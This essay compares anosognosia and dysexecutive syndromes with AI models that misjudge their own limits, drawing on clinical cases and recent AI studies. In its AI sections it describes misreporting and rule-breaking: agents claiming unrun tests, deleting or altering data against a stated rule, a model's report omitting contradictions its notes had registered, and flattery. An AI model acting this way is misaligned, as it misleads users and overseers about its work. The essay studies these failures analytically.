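# Anosognosia and Dysexecutive Syndromes as Analogies for AI Systems Unaware of Their Own Limits

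## Two clinical conditions and the AI failures compared with them

Anosognosia is a patient's failure to recognise their own deficit, such as paralysis or blindness, after brain damage. A dysexecutive syndrome impairs planning, inhibition, switching between tasks or keeping to a goal, but leaves many other abilities intact. It often follows damage to the frontal lobes, though other damage can also cause it. Doctors were already describing patients with each condition in the nineteenth century. Researchers and commentators have recently compared AI systems with these patients because a capable system may misjudge its abilities, report work it did not do, or state a rule and then break it.

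C.C., an 80-year-old woman, had lost the use of the left side of her body after a stroke in the right half of her brain. The book chapter *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* reprints parts of an interview with her that Berti and colleagues published in 1998. C.C. could name the hospital she was in, but she said that she could move her left arm. The examiner held up a finger on her right side and asked her to touch it with her left hand. Her hand did not move, but she said that she had touched the finger. Later, the examiner asked her to clap. She raised her right hand and moved it as if the left were meeting it. When the examiner remarked that there had been no sound, she replied, "I never make any noise." She was wrong about both what she could do and what she had just done. It is unlikely that she had noticed her failures and then forgotten them, because she claimed to be clapping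 while her left hand lay still.

E.V.R. was a successful 35-year-old accountant when surgeons removed a large tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) retells his history from Eslinger and Damasio's 1985 report. He went back to work after three months, then resigned to go into a building partnership with a former colleague whom the firm had dismissed, and lost all his savings. Several later employers dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. Before buying even a small item, he compared brands, prices and methods of purchase at length. Yet two years after the operation his verbal IQ was 120, and he could discuss the economy and world affairs. Examiners gave him a story about a psychiatrist who refuses to treat a man because he once resorted to cannibalism to stay alive. E.V.R. answered that the psychiatrist's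 duty was to treat the patient, not to judge him. Loring and Meador regard this contrast, between good judgement of described situations and bad judgement in his own life, as the most valuable part of the case. But the problems he solved in the examining room were other people's, so the case does not show him breaking a rule he had just set for himself.

### Where the names come from

Gabriel Anton, a neuropsychiatrist in Graz, wrote the most detailed early account of patients who did not notice a neurological loss. In an 1899 paper he described a woman who did not notice that she had gone completely blind, although she complained a good deal about other things. She reached out to touch whatever the doctors put before her, as blind people do, and calmly confirmed that she could see it, though examinations almost every day showed that she could not. Neurologists still call unawareness of blindness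 Anton's syndrome. A later patient with the condition, H.S., heard keys jingle and guessed correctly what they were. When the examiner silently moved them under the table and asked what they looked like, H.S. described a big ring and a dark key-bit and said that she was seeing a key.

The general term "anosognosia" dates from 11 June 1914, when the neurologist Joseph Babinski told the Neurological Society of Paris about two women who denied that their left sides were paralysed. He proposed the word, from the Greek for absence of knowledge of illness, for patients who "ignorent ou paraissent ignorer" (do not know of, or seem not to know of) their paralysis, as quoted in Viader's *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie*. He included "seem" deliberately, since he asked in the same talk whether the unawareness was real or feigned and left the question open. Several of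 the neurologists present said that they had seen similar patients, but Viader credits Babinski with recognising that the phenomenon was distinctive and naming it.

In that talk Babinski also coined the word "anosodiaphoria" to describe paralysed patients who knew of their paralysis but seemed to attach no more importance to it than to a trivial malaise. The word still means acknowledging a deficit while showing little concern about it. The distinction is also useful outside neurology, because admitting a fault does not always mean treating it as important.

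Dysexecutive syndrome is a much newer term, but doctors had seen the condition long before it was named. In 1868 the physician John Harlow described the changed character of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose skull an iron bar had pierced twenty years earlier. Gage made many plans, Harlow wrote, "no sooner arranged than they are abandoned". For most of those twenty years, American medical journals had relied on another doctor's account and reported that Gage had recovered completely. Later writers usually cite *Frontal amnesia and the dysexecutive syndrome* (Baddeley and Wilson, 1988) for the term. The paper describes a patient with damage to both frontal lobes. He could repeat a string of digits as well as a healthy person, but he had almost no memory for events, did poorly on some learning tasks, and confabulated, giving partly invented accounts of his own past without intending to deceive.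 Baddeley and Wilson concluded that he had both ordinary amnesia and a dysexecutive syndrome, and that the combination explained his symptoms without any special "frontal" kind of amnesia.

The term "dysexecutive" describes a loss of function, while the older term "frontal syndrome" refers to a part of the brain, which is an imperfect guide to function. Loring and Meador describe K.M., a young man with epilepsy who had about a third of the frontal lobes surgically removed on both sides. Afterwards his temper improved, he sorted cards by category without difficulty, and his measured IQ rose from 83 to 94, although the testers had switched to a different form of the test. The case shows that clinicians cannot diagnose a dysexecutive syndrome from a brain scan alone. It is not evidence that frontal tissue is dispensable, because his frontal lobes had been badly damaged before the operation.

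### What the examiner does at the bedside

The standard method for assessing anosognosia for paralysis is a graded interview. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, trace it to a scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. The examiner begins by asking how the patient is. A patient who mentions the paralysis in response scores 0. One who mentions it only when asked about the strength of the limbs scores 1, and one who acknowledges it only after the examiner demonstrates it scores 2. A patient who never acknowledges it during the examination scores 3. Ten years later, Berti and colleagues also asked patients to touch the examiner's hand with their paralysed hand and then say whether they had done so, and to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could carry out various actions.

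The demonstration separates patients who would otherwise look alike. Some overestimate themselves until they try the movement and notice that it has failed, which clinicians call emergent awareness. Others watch the attempt fail and still claim that they can move. Beccherle and colleagues warn that when the interview is repeated, patients may learn which answers the examiner expects and give them without having become any more aware.

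Such a scale does not detect anosodiaphoria, because it grades whether patients acknowledge their paralysis, and these patients do. The examiner has to notice that they talk about it with indifference.

A dysexecutive syndrome is harder to detect in a short examination. Executive control is the set of processes that keep behaviour on a goal despite habit, distraction and changing demands. *Frontal Lobe Functions* (Chayer and Freedman, 2001) explains that these processes are little needed when somebody else supplies the goal and the structure. Patients with frontal damage therefore perform adequately in well-structured settings, such as an examination, while their impairment in daily life may be striking. To try to get round this, short batteries include tasks that put a habit or a distraction in the way. The Frontal Assessment Battery has six, which cover inhibition, mental flexibility and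 sensitivity to interference, among other things. An older test, the Frontal Lobe Score, identified 92.3% of patients with frontal damage, but it also flagged a quarter of those with damage elsewhere. Some clinicians also give the patient's carer a questionnaire about behaviour at home.

Behaviour around ordinary objects can reveal more than a test score. In work that Loring and Meador summarise, the neurologist François Lhermitte took a former domestic worker with frontal damage into a room with a buffet and about twenty people. Without being asked, she unstacked the chairs, arranged the glasses and offered to serve the food. In the same room, an engineer with frontal damage helped himself like a guest. Both took their goals from their surroundings but believed they had acted of their own accord.

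### How often anosognosia follows a stroke

In the review by Beccherle and colleagues, estimates of how many patients with paralysis are unaware of it range from 15% to 54.1%. *Incidence and diagnosis of anosognosia for hemiparesis revisited* (Baier and Karnath, 2005) reports a similar range of 17% to 58% in earlier studies.

Much of the variation in reported rates of anosognosia comes from when patients are tested. Vocat, Staub and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), followed 58 patients who had weakness on the left side after a stroke in the right hemisphere. Within three days of the stroke, 32% had anosognosia for the weakness, falling to 18% about a week later and 5% at six months. A study that recruits in the emergency ward and one that recruits in a rehabilitation clinic will therefore report different rates. Results can change even within a single day, since patients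 may describe their condition correctly and deny it a few minutes later.

Reported rates of anosognosia also depend on the diagnostic cut-off, and Baier and Karnath examined 128 patients to find out whether it explained the variation in those rates. The doubtful cases are patients who score 1 on the interview because they mention their weakness only when asked about it. Such a patient may be unaware of the weakness, or he may have mentioned his pain first because it troubled him more. Researchers who count all these patients as anosognosic will report a higher rate than those who count only patients who still deny the weakness when asked directly.

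Estimates also depend on which patients are included. Vocat and colleagues screened 337 patients with right-hemisphere damage to arrive at their 58, leaving out people without clear arm weakness and those too confused to assess. Disorientation went together with anosognosia among the patients they tested, so leaving out the most confused may have lowered their figures. They also left out all patients with left-hemisphere damage, since many of these have lost language and cannot answer an interview. The rate of anosognosia found in such patients depends heavily on the method. The systematic review *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* lists a 1992 questionnaire study that found three cases, or 15.8%. Della Sala and colleagues instead showed patients drawings of two-handed and two-footed actions, asked them to mark how well they could manage each, and compared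 the marks with a carer's. According to Beccherle and colleagues, 40% of the 33 left-hemisphere patients then showed signs of anosognosia. The two studies tested different patients, so the drawings cannot account for the whole gap, but verbal interviews clearly have trouble detecting unawareness in people who have lost some language.

### Unawareness, poor control and low ability

In a dissociation, one ability fails while another survives, and the dissociation is double when a second case shows the reverse. Technical rules govern what researchers can conclude from these patterns, but the patterns are enough to distinguish three things that are easily confused: failing to recognise a deficit, failing to control one's actions, and having little ability in the first place.

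Anosognosia can be selective. One patient may deny being blind in half the visual field but accept being paralysed, while another does the reverse. Anton's blind patient acknowledged her difficulties with language. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, takes this selectivity to suggest that brain damage can disrupt the monitoring of one function at a time, rather than a single control function in the frontal lobes. Consistent with this, Vocat and colleagues found that anosognosia for paralysis had no significant relation to scores on tests of frontal function, or to patients' accuracy in predicting how they would do on tasks that involved no movement. But the lack of a significant correlation among 58 patients is weak evidence that no relation exists, and Starkstein and colleagues had reported one in 1992. Neurologists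 have not settled on a theory of the condition, and proposed explanations range from lost sensation to a motivated refusal to know.

What patients say about their paralysis can also conflict with what they do. Some deny it but sensibly stay in bed, while others admit it when asked and then try to get up and walk. Awareness in speech and in action are therefore worth checking separately.

Low general ability is distinct from both conditions. E.V.R. ruined himself despite an above-average IQ, and neurologists observed early on that anosognosia occurs in patients whose mental powers are otherwise fairly well preserved. Conversely, a person of modest ability may know exactly what he cannot do. Self-assessment, meaning what a person or system says or implies about its own ability or performance, can also be too low. In 1991 Hartmann and colleagues described a man who insisted that he was blind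 and that he judged horses by sound and feel, although he could name objects, colours and famous faces in one region of his visual field.

The two clinical conditions overlap. Chayer and Freedman include self-monitoring among the requirements of executive control, and they list disturbed insight among the consequences of damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Lhermitte's patients had lost some control over their actions and did not notice the loss. When a patient or a machine does the wrong thing and reports that all is well, observers still have to find out how much of the problem comes from faulty action and how much from faulty reporting.

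### Language models, AI agents and their failures

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the values until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, commonly by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. In use, it produces its output one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text so far, including what the model has itself produced. The model produces descriptions of its own abilities by the same process, and experiments are needed to determine whether anything inside it tracks the truth of those descriptions.

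An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. A surrounding program reads the model's output, carries out any command in it, such as running code or searching the web, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This repeats until the model writes a closing message. The program normally keeps a log of the commands, so an observer can compare the closing message with the log, just as C.C.'s examiner could compare her "yes" with a hand that had not moved.

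Four invented examples illustrate the failures. A model misjudges its ability if it gives itself a 90% chance of solving each of a hundred programming problems and solves fifty. An agent claims work it has not done if it reports that all the tests passed but the log contains no test run. An agent breaks a stated rule if it writes in its plan that it will delete nothing without permission and, ten steps later, deletes a folder without asking. A model decides badly despite high test scores if it passes an accountancy exam but, when running a small simulated shop, runs out of money because it keeps ordering stock that does not sell.

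Each of these failures has possible explanations that involve neither awareness nor control in any clinical sense. The rule may have dropped out of the text that the program passes to the model. Training may have rewarded reports that looked finished, whether or not the work was. Passing an examination may take different skills from running a shop. A wrong answer by itself shows only a limit of ability. To show that a system misjudged its ability, an observer also needs the system's own estimate of its performance. To show a failure of control, the observer needs evidence that the rule was still in the system's input and that the system could have followed it.

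### Three views of the comparison

C.C. and E.V.R. are so strange because they are competent in some ways but lack a check on that competence. Those who think the comparison describes AI well argue that AI systems likewise have skill without the self-monitoring or self-control that usually comes with it in people.

Critics reply that the comparison misdescribes AI systems. C.C. had a working arm until her stroke, and her unawareness was the loss of an ability she once had. A language model was never injured and has no earlier healthy state, so calling it anosognosic may suggest that it has a damaged self, when it is only a program with certain error rates.

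A third group would apply the clinical methods to AI systems, but not the diagnosis. Neurologists have long used methods that don't require the subject to have a brain. They ask the same question in several ways, confront a person with a failure, compare the person's self-rating with a carer's, and look for one ability that survives where another fails.

The disagreement depends partly on facts about the systems, including whether, and by how much, they misjudge what they can do and what they have done. Another relevant fact is what happens in a model's internal representations, the numerical activity that researchers can measure while it processes text. If these contain information about a failure that the model's report leaves out, the model has something in common with the patient who denies his paralysis but stays in bed. If they contain none, it resembles a patient who has no trace of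 the knowledge. Other open questions are whether a system that states a rule correctly can still fail to follow it when the rule is in plain view, and whether good test scores can hide poor decisions, as E.V.R.'s did. Some patients correct themselves when an examiner shows them the failure and others do not, and researchers can test whether AI systems do.

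## The view that AI systems have skill without self-monitoring or self-control

This view draws on evidence from the brain, where a skill can survive the loss of the ability to supervise it. The MIT Press Reader's *A Tale About the Frontal Lobes as Told by a Neurologist* retells the neurologist Frank Benson's case of a man with frontal damage. The man had diabetes insipidus, and his doctors had to limit how much water he drank. Staff told him not to drink and to keep away from the water fountain. Within minutes he was drinking from it. When they asked what they had just told him, he answered at once, "Don't drink any water; don't go near the water fountain." He understood and remembered the instruction, but it did not guide what he did.

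People who hold this view argue that AI systems have skills like those such patients keep, but show no reliable signs of the supervision the patients lose. Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) gives the example of models that state the correct procedure for comparing decimals and still answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. On this view, neither fluency nor a high test score is evidence of insight in AI systems. In people both usually are some evidence, because someone who explains a procedure well can usually carry it out and notices when it goes wrong. Benson's patient is an exception. People with Wernicke's aphasia are a different kind of exception, since they speak fluently but often make little sense. *AI Chatbots Mirror a Human Brain Disorder*, from Neuroscience News, reports that researchers have compared chatbots with these patients too.

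The argument works better as a warning about AI systems than as a diagnosis of them. The patients show that skill and supervision can separate in a brain, but only evidence about neural networks can show whether they separate there too. Discounting fluency as a sign of insight removes one reason to believe that a system has insight, but it does not show that insight is missing. Many holders of the view go further and say what is missing, though they do not all name the same thing.

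### Three different deficits

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reconcile its accounts and forbids it to alter any entry. In one case, the agent overlooks a £40,000 mismatch and reports that the books balance, unaware of its error. In a second, it finds the mismatch and repeats in its notes that it must not alter entries, but fails to control its actions and alters one to make the totals agree. In a third, it records the mismatch in its notes and leaves the entries alone, but gives the discovery no weight and writes a report mostly about inconsistent date formats. Writers on AI often describe all three as a lack of "self-awareness", though an engineer would need to fix each one differently.

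The psychiatrist Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, draws one of these distinctions in clinical terms: "Anosognosia is a failure of perception; anosodiaphoria is a failure of concern." He uses the terms to describe behaviour and does not suggest that a model has a lesion or feelings.

### No awareness

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, make the claim about awareness testable. Engineers often save memory by storing a model's adjustable values at lower numerical precision, which is called quantization, and severe quantization can damage performance. Izawa and colleagues suggest that quantization may impair what a model can do without changing its self-assessment, much as C.C.'s stroke took away the use of her arm but not her belief that she could use it. Their design improves on ordinary comparisons between chatbots and patients because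 the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can ask the model the same questions before and after.

Much of the everyday evidence is weaker than that. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Carnegie Mellon University researchers asked four language models and a group of people how well they expected to do at trivia, at predicting football games and Academy Awards, and at a picture-guessing game. Both the models and the people tended to overrate themselves, so overconfidence before a task cannot by itself show that a machine lacks a faculty that healthy people have. To show that, researchers would also have to find that the machine's self-assessment stays the same when its performance gives it reason to change.

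### No control

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan trace the fault to the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer weights each part of the text it is given and combines the information accordingly, an operation called attention. Patel told the journalist Eric Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that this weighting only softly constrains a strong habit. He argues that people can use a goal to set priorities from the outset and keep the habitual response suppressed, which psychologists call top-down control. His group tested models on the Stroop task, which requires naming the colour a word is printed in and ignoring the colour it spells. The models did well on short lists of mismatched words but went back to reading the words as the lists grew longer.

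The claim became more careful between versions. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, the preprint by Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), said that executive control is lacking in artificial attention. The abstract of the 2026 journal article, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, says instead that transformers lack "an explicit architecture" for it. The later claim is easier to defend, but it proves less. Engineers did not build an explicit mechanism for grammar into language models either, yet training produced grammatical text. Whether training can also produce executive control is a question about what models do, which their architecture alone does not settle.

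Zhang calls his version "computational split-brain syndrome" and compares models with patients who can describe actions that they cannot perform. He gives three causes. A model's numerical representation of "9.11" blends the many contexts in which those characters appeared, including software version numbers. The parts of the network that calculate results only approximate them. Training by text prediction teaches a model to imitate both explanations of a procedure and instances of it, but nothing makes the explanation govern the instance. The name fits loosely, since neurologists use "split-brain" for patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres.

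The fault Zhang describes also differs from the one in Benson's account. The man at the fountain was able not to drink, but if Zhang is right, his models cannot do the arithmetic reliably, and their trouble is partly a lack of ability hidden by good explanations. Zhang limits his analysis to models working without tools or step-by-step reasoning aids. Many people now use systems that have both, so he could be right about the model alone even if his conclusion mostly does not apply to those systems.

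Research suggests that a model can have plenty of memory and still have trouble using it. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that on most tasks language models could hold substantially more in working memory than people can, but did relatively worse when they also had to process what they were holding.

### No sense of what matters

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a patient of this kind in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had read about a man who lost his emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man stayed articulate, could solve little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever did not name him. The story resembles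 that of E.V.R., although the cause of the damage was different.

Sutskever told the story to make a point about how people learn. His host had asked what in human life corresponds to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Sutskever thought evolution might have given people something that text may not supply, and he suggested that emotions serve partly as a value function. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way whether things are going well. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game ends. A teenager learning to drive senses immediately how badly it is going and can correct himself without a teacher's score.

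Sutskever hedged the analogy. When his host asked whether pre-training might supply this sense implicitly, he replied that it could, but that this was not completely obvious. He also said that anything a system can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. He considered it more fundamental that models generalise much worse than people, meaning that they carry over less of what they have learned to new situations. The patient therefore illustrates something that today's models may lack, but Sutskever did not claim to have found the cause of their failures.

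Sutskever's remark about unawareness came earlier in the conversation and concerned a different puzzle, why models score so well on hard tests when their economic effect lags so far behind. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and makes a repair that introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, it apologises again and brings back the first. The "more whimsical" of his two explanations was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded and "a little bit too unaware", although it also makes them more aware in other ways.

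Sutskever's other explanation was that companies design training tasks to resemble the tests because they want good scores when they release a model. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. His host expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that this was "basically what's going on" and that models are like the first student, only more so. He evidently took this explanation more seriously than the one he had called whimsical. It also competes with the clinical comparison, because the over-practised student is not missing any faculty. His scores overstate his general ability because he has prepared so heavily for that kind of problem.

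Fukui's example of missing concern is more direct. He planted contradictions between distant sections of long documents and had AI agents review them, each agent seeing only some of the sections. In one run on a contract, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its private notes that every asymmetry in the document favoured the same party. The final report mentioned none of the four contradictions and praised the quality of the team's work. Fukui concludes that the system had registered the fault and given it no weight. The notes are weak evidence for this, because a contract can favour one side throughout without contradicting itself. Fukui also could not establish how common such runs are. He had a language model pick out falsely reassuring reports, but across three versions of the instructions only 17% to 50% of its picks were correct.

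### McGilchrist's comparison with the left hemisphere

The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist (2026), in *Boyle Lecture 2026*, compares AI with the left hemisphere of the brain. In his example, a bird picking a seed out of gravel needs narrow attention for the seed and broad, open attention for everything else, including predators. He holds that the left hemisphere supplies the narrow kind and the right hemisphere the broad kind. In his account, the left hemisphere grasps and manipulates, working from a simplified map of the world. He calls its realm "rather like that of artificial intelligence" because both are closed systems that cannot reach outside themselves to see their own limits.

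He extends the comparison to values, arguing that the left hemisphere cares about power and usefulness. It can recognise that people prize goodness or beauty, but only from the outside, by asking what they are good for. He says the same is true of AI. He also points out that the left hemisphere calculates faster and more accurately than the right but is worse at estimating, and he takes this as a sign that it does not understand what it is calculating.

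Prospect's *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory* (2022) grants that left-brain and right-brain theories have partly earned their poor reputation. Almost any statement about the brain has a counterexample, and the popular picture of left-brained scientists and right-brained artists is misleading at best. The reviewer still defends McGilchrist, who also rejects that picture. McGilchrist accepts that both hemispheres take part in everything and claims only that they attend to the world in different ways. This claim avoids the old objections but is harder to refute, because finding an ability in the "wrong" hemisphere no longer counts against it.

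McGilchrist's main evidence comes from about 25 bizarre delusional syndromes he examined, all but one of which occur always or mostly after damage to the right hemisphere. Anosognosia for paralysis seems to follow the same pattern, but some of the imbalance may arise because patients with left-hemisphere damage are difficult to interview. Even if the hemisphere theory were entirely correct, it would be evidence about brains, not AI systems. McGilchrist bases the comparison with AI systems on his general picture of what machines do and offers no measurements of them, so his lecture is best read as a hypothesis about AI.

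### Predictions, and whether greater skill should cure the fault

The three deficits would show up in different places, and so would the effects of the rival cause Sutskever proposes, which is that models have practised too much on things that resemble the tests.

| Explanation | Failures to expect | What should help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No awareness | Self-assessment stays the same when ability drops | Reliable outside information about errors | Confidence that falls on the tasks the system then fails |
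| No control | The system states a rule and breaks it, more often as the competing habit strengthens or the text lengthens | A program that blocks the forbidden action | Steady rule-keeping in conflicts unlike any in training |
| No sense of what matters | Good work when someone else sets the goal, poor choices about what to check, report or drop | Someone else to rank the goals | Sound priorities in long, open-ended work |
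| Over-practice on tests | Good work on familiar kinds of task and poor work on unfamiliar ones, whether or not they call for self-monitoring | Broader training, or better generalisation | Equally good work on unfamiliar tasks |

All of these accounts imply that greater skill should reduce the number of failures, because a system that rarely errs has few errors to overlook. They differ on whether the remaining errors become easier for the system to recognise and correct. The claim about awareness makes no firm prediction about this. Self-assessment may improve like any other skill if developers reward its accuracy, but it may not if they reward only correct answers.

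Suketu Patel told Dolan that with more training data models could probably handle much longer Stroop lists. He would count that as task-specific control acquired through exposure, so a perfect Stroop score would not refute his claim. He calls the hope that general control will emerge from scale alone a "wager". Researchers would have to test his claim with conflicts between rule and habit that the model has not met in training. He also discounts models that write code to solve the task, since they avoid the conflict instead of resolving it. That is reasonable for comparing models with human attention, but a company that needs the right answer may not care how the system got it.

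Zhang expects the syndrome he describes to persist in larger models until someone changes the architecture, and he regards step-by-step reasoning and tools as workarounds. Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, but he thinks researchers can probably find a way to make machines learn as robustly as people do, since people are proof that it is possible. McGilchrist rules out any cure. He says a machine gets no nearer to reality by simulating it more closely, just as an inch stretched to trillions of miles is no nearer to infinity. No test score could refute this claim, because he could treat any success as a better simulation.

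Fukui's results show that a developer who counts only the errors a system misses could mistake a greater tendency to raise alarms for growing insight. Every model that could find his planted contradictions when it read the whole document lost at least two-thirds of its detection rate when he divided the document among agents. He argues that better models will not remove this loss, because no agent sees both halves of a contradiction. Across five successive Anthropic models, the share of contradictions that the divided system missed fell from 94.4% to 73.8%, but the rate of false alarms on documents without contradictions rose from 1.0% to 9.4%. In an analysis he devised after seeing the data, Fukui found that the later models mainly raised alarms more readily and were little better at telling flawed documents from sound ones.

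## The view that the comparison misdescribes systems that were never injured

Critics accept that most of the failures described so far occur, but they dispute the explanation. Calling a system anosognosic suggests that it could once notice its faults, that damage took this ability away, and that it now sincerely believes it is well, and critics doubt all three claims. Some add that ordinary facts about training explain the failures without the neurological comparison.

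### An ability lost and an ability never built

Neurologists define anosognosia partly as the loss of an ability the patient once had. In *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that engineers built language models to complete text, and that the models never learned the working picture of the world they would need to check their own answers. If so, they cannot have lost the ability to monitor themselves, because they never had it. Soon after GPT-5 came out in 2025, Marcus asked it for an illustrated list of Canadian prime ministers, and the list had William Lyon Mackenzie King dying before he was born. An error from 2025 is poor evidence about current systems, but the argument that the models never had this ability does not depend on it.

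A student may then be a better comparison than a stroke patient. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that people learn to admit uncertainty mostly outside school, where making up someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment, while developers still judge models mainly by exams.

Medicine also has names for abilities that never developed. Doctors speak of acquired dyslexia when brain damage takes away an adult's ability to read, and of developmental dyslexia when a child has unusual trouble learning to read. Someone could likewise drop the idea of an injury and keep the rest of the comparison. Experimenters can also injure a model on purpose, as Izawa and colleagues did by storing its numerical values less precisely. Developers who keep copies of a model from each stage of training can check whether a later stage removed an ability that an earlier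 copy had.

Whether a deficit came from an injury still affects how it is likely to change and how to treat it. Anosognosia for paralysis often fades within months of a stroke, but a released model's parameters normally stay fixed until its developer changes them, so there is no reason to expect it to recover with time. A therapist tries to restore an ability the patient once had, while a developer may have to create it.

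### Beliefs that resist evidence and answers that follow the prompt

Some patients defend their false beliefs fiercely. In *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (Skywritings, 2025), an exchange with the chatbot Claude, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad mentions Clive Wearing, a gentle man with severe amnesia who could turn violent when people confronted him with evidence of it. Harnad writes that Claude does the reverse, because its developers have trained it to admit fault at once, apologise profusely and look for an answer that will please. Its false claims do not look much like delusions if it drops them when first challenged.

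A model's claims about itself may not concern that model in particular. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their own behaviour and that of other models, and found that the descriptions fitted both about equally well. The paper calls these descriptions a generic prior, meaning a general expectation about what such systems are like, expressed in the first person. Unlike C.C., who held a mistaken view of their own case, a model that repeats a stock description of AI systems may hold no view of its own case.

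The same paper complicates this reading. The models' self-assessments carried some information, but in some models it pointed the wrong way. The paper takes this as a sign that the information is garbled on the way to the report, not missing.

Patients are also less rigid than the objection assumes, since some waver within minutes and others admit the problem once they see the movement fail. A model's quick apology doesn't show insight either, because an apology is the most likely reply to a user who has just objected, whether or not the answer was wrong. When Harnad complained several times about Claude's flattery, Claude agreed with him and then flattered him again. To test whether a model's admissions mean anything, an examiner should also object to some of its correct answers and count how many it withdraws.

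### Denials of abilities that exist

A patient with anosognosia errs only by claiming an ability that is gone, whereas language models both overstate and understate what they know or can do. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) presented models with stories of people in danger from violence and found that some claimed protective capabilities they did not have. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) found that classifiers for detecting untruthful answers flagged models' denials of knowledge they probably had.

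Training may produce some of these denials directly. DeTure's *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) asked 115 models about their preferences, had each respond to a creative prompt of its own choosing, and then gave them a structured survey about their experience. Denial in response to the first question was the best predictor of denial in the survey, but models that had chosen to write about consciousness were less likely to deny experience afterwards. The paper concludes that developers train models to make these denials and that the denials depend on context. It then argues that nobody should trust such a model about its capabilities either. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a company can teach a model a fixed answer on one subject and still reward accuracy on others. The paper also credits Claude as a co-author, which is a reason for caution about a study of how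 AI systems describe themselves.

Neurology has cases of underclaiming too, such as Hartmann's patient, who insisted that he was blind although he could still name objects. But he and C.C. were different people with different injuries. When one system both claims a power it lacks and disclaims knowledge it has, unawareness of a deficit describes only the first behaviour. Defenders of the comparison can still use it if they limit it to overclaiming, which is common enough. The chatbots in the study that Bittel describes, for example, tended to overrate themselves before a task.

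### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and two co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, offer an explanation of confident error that does not assume the model lacks a faculty. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their argument begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine using the finished model as a judge that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Test the judge on a mixture that is half valid statements and half errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

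error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities, around that threshold, depart from those of the training text. Training tends to make δ small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the other subtracted term is small as well. Whatever a judge could not learn to tell apart, the model will therefore often get wrong. Spelling follows patterns and causes little trouble. A birthday that appears once in the training text follows none, and if a fifth of the birthdays there appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives. This holds even when every statement in the training text is true.

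Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage that answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model knows the answers to 60. On each of the other 40, its best guess has a one-in-four chance of being right.

| | Guesses when unsure | Answers "I don't know" when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 0 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 70 | 60 |
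| Score if each error costs 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | −20 | 60 |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A guess then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points.

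*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, but subtracting a point for each error would give it −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks listed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

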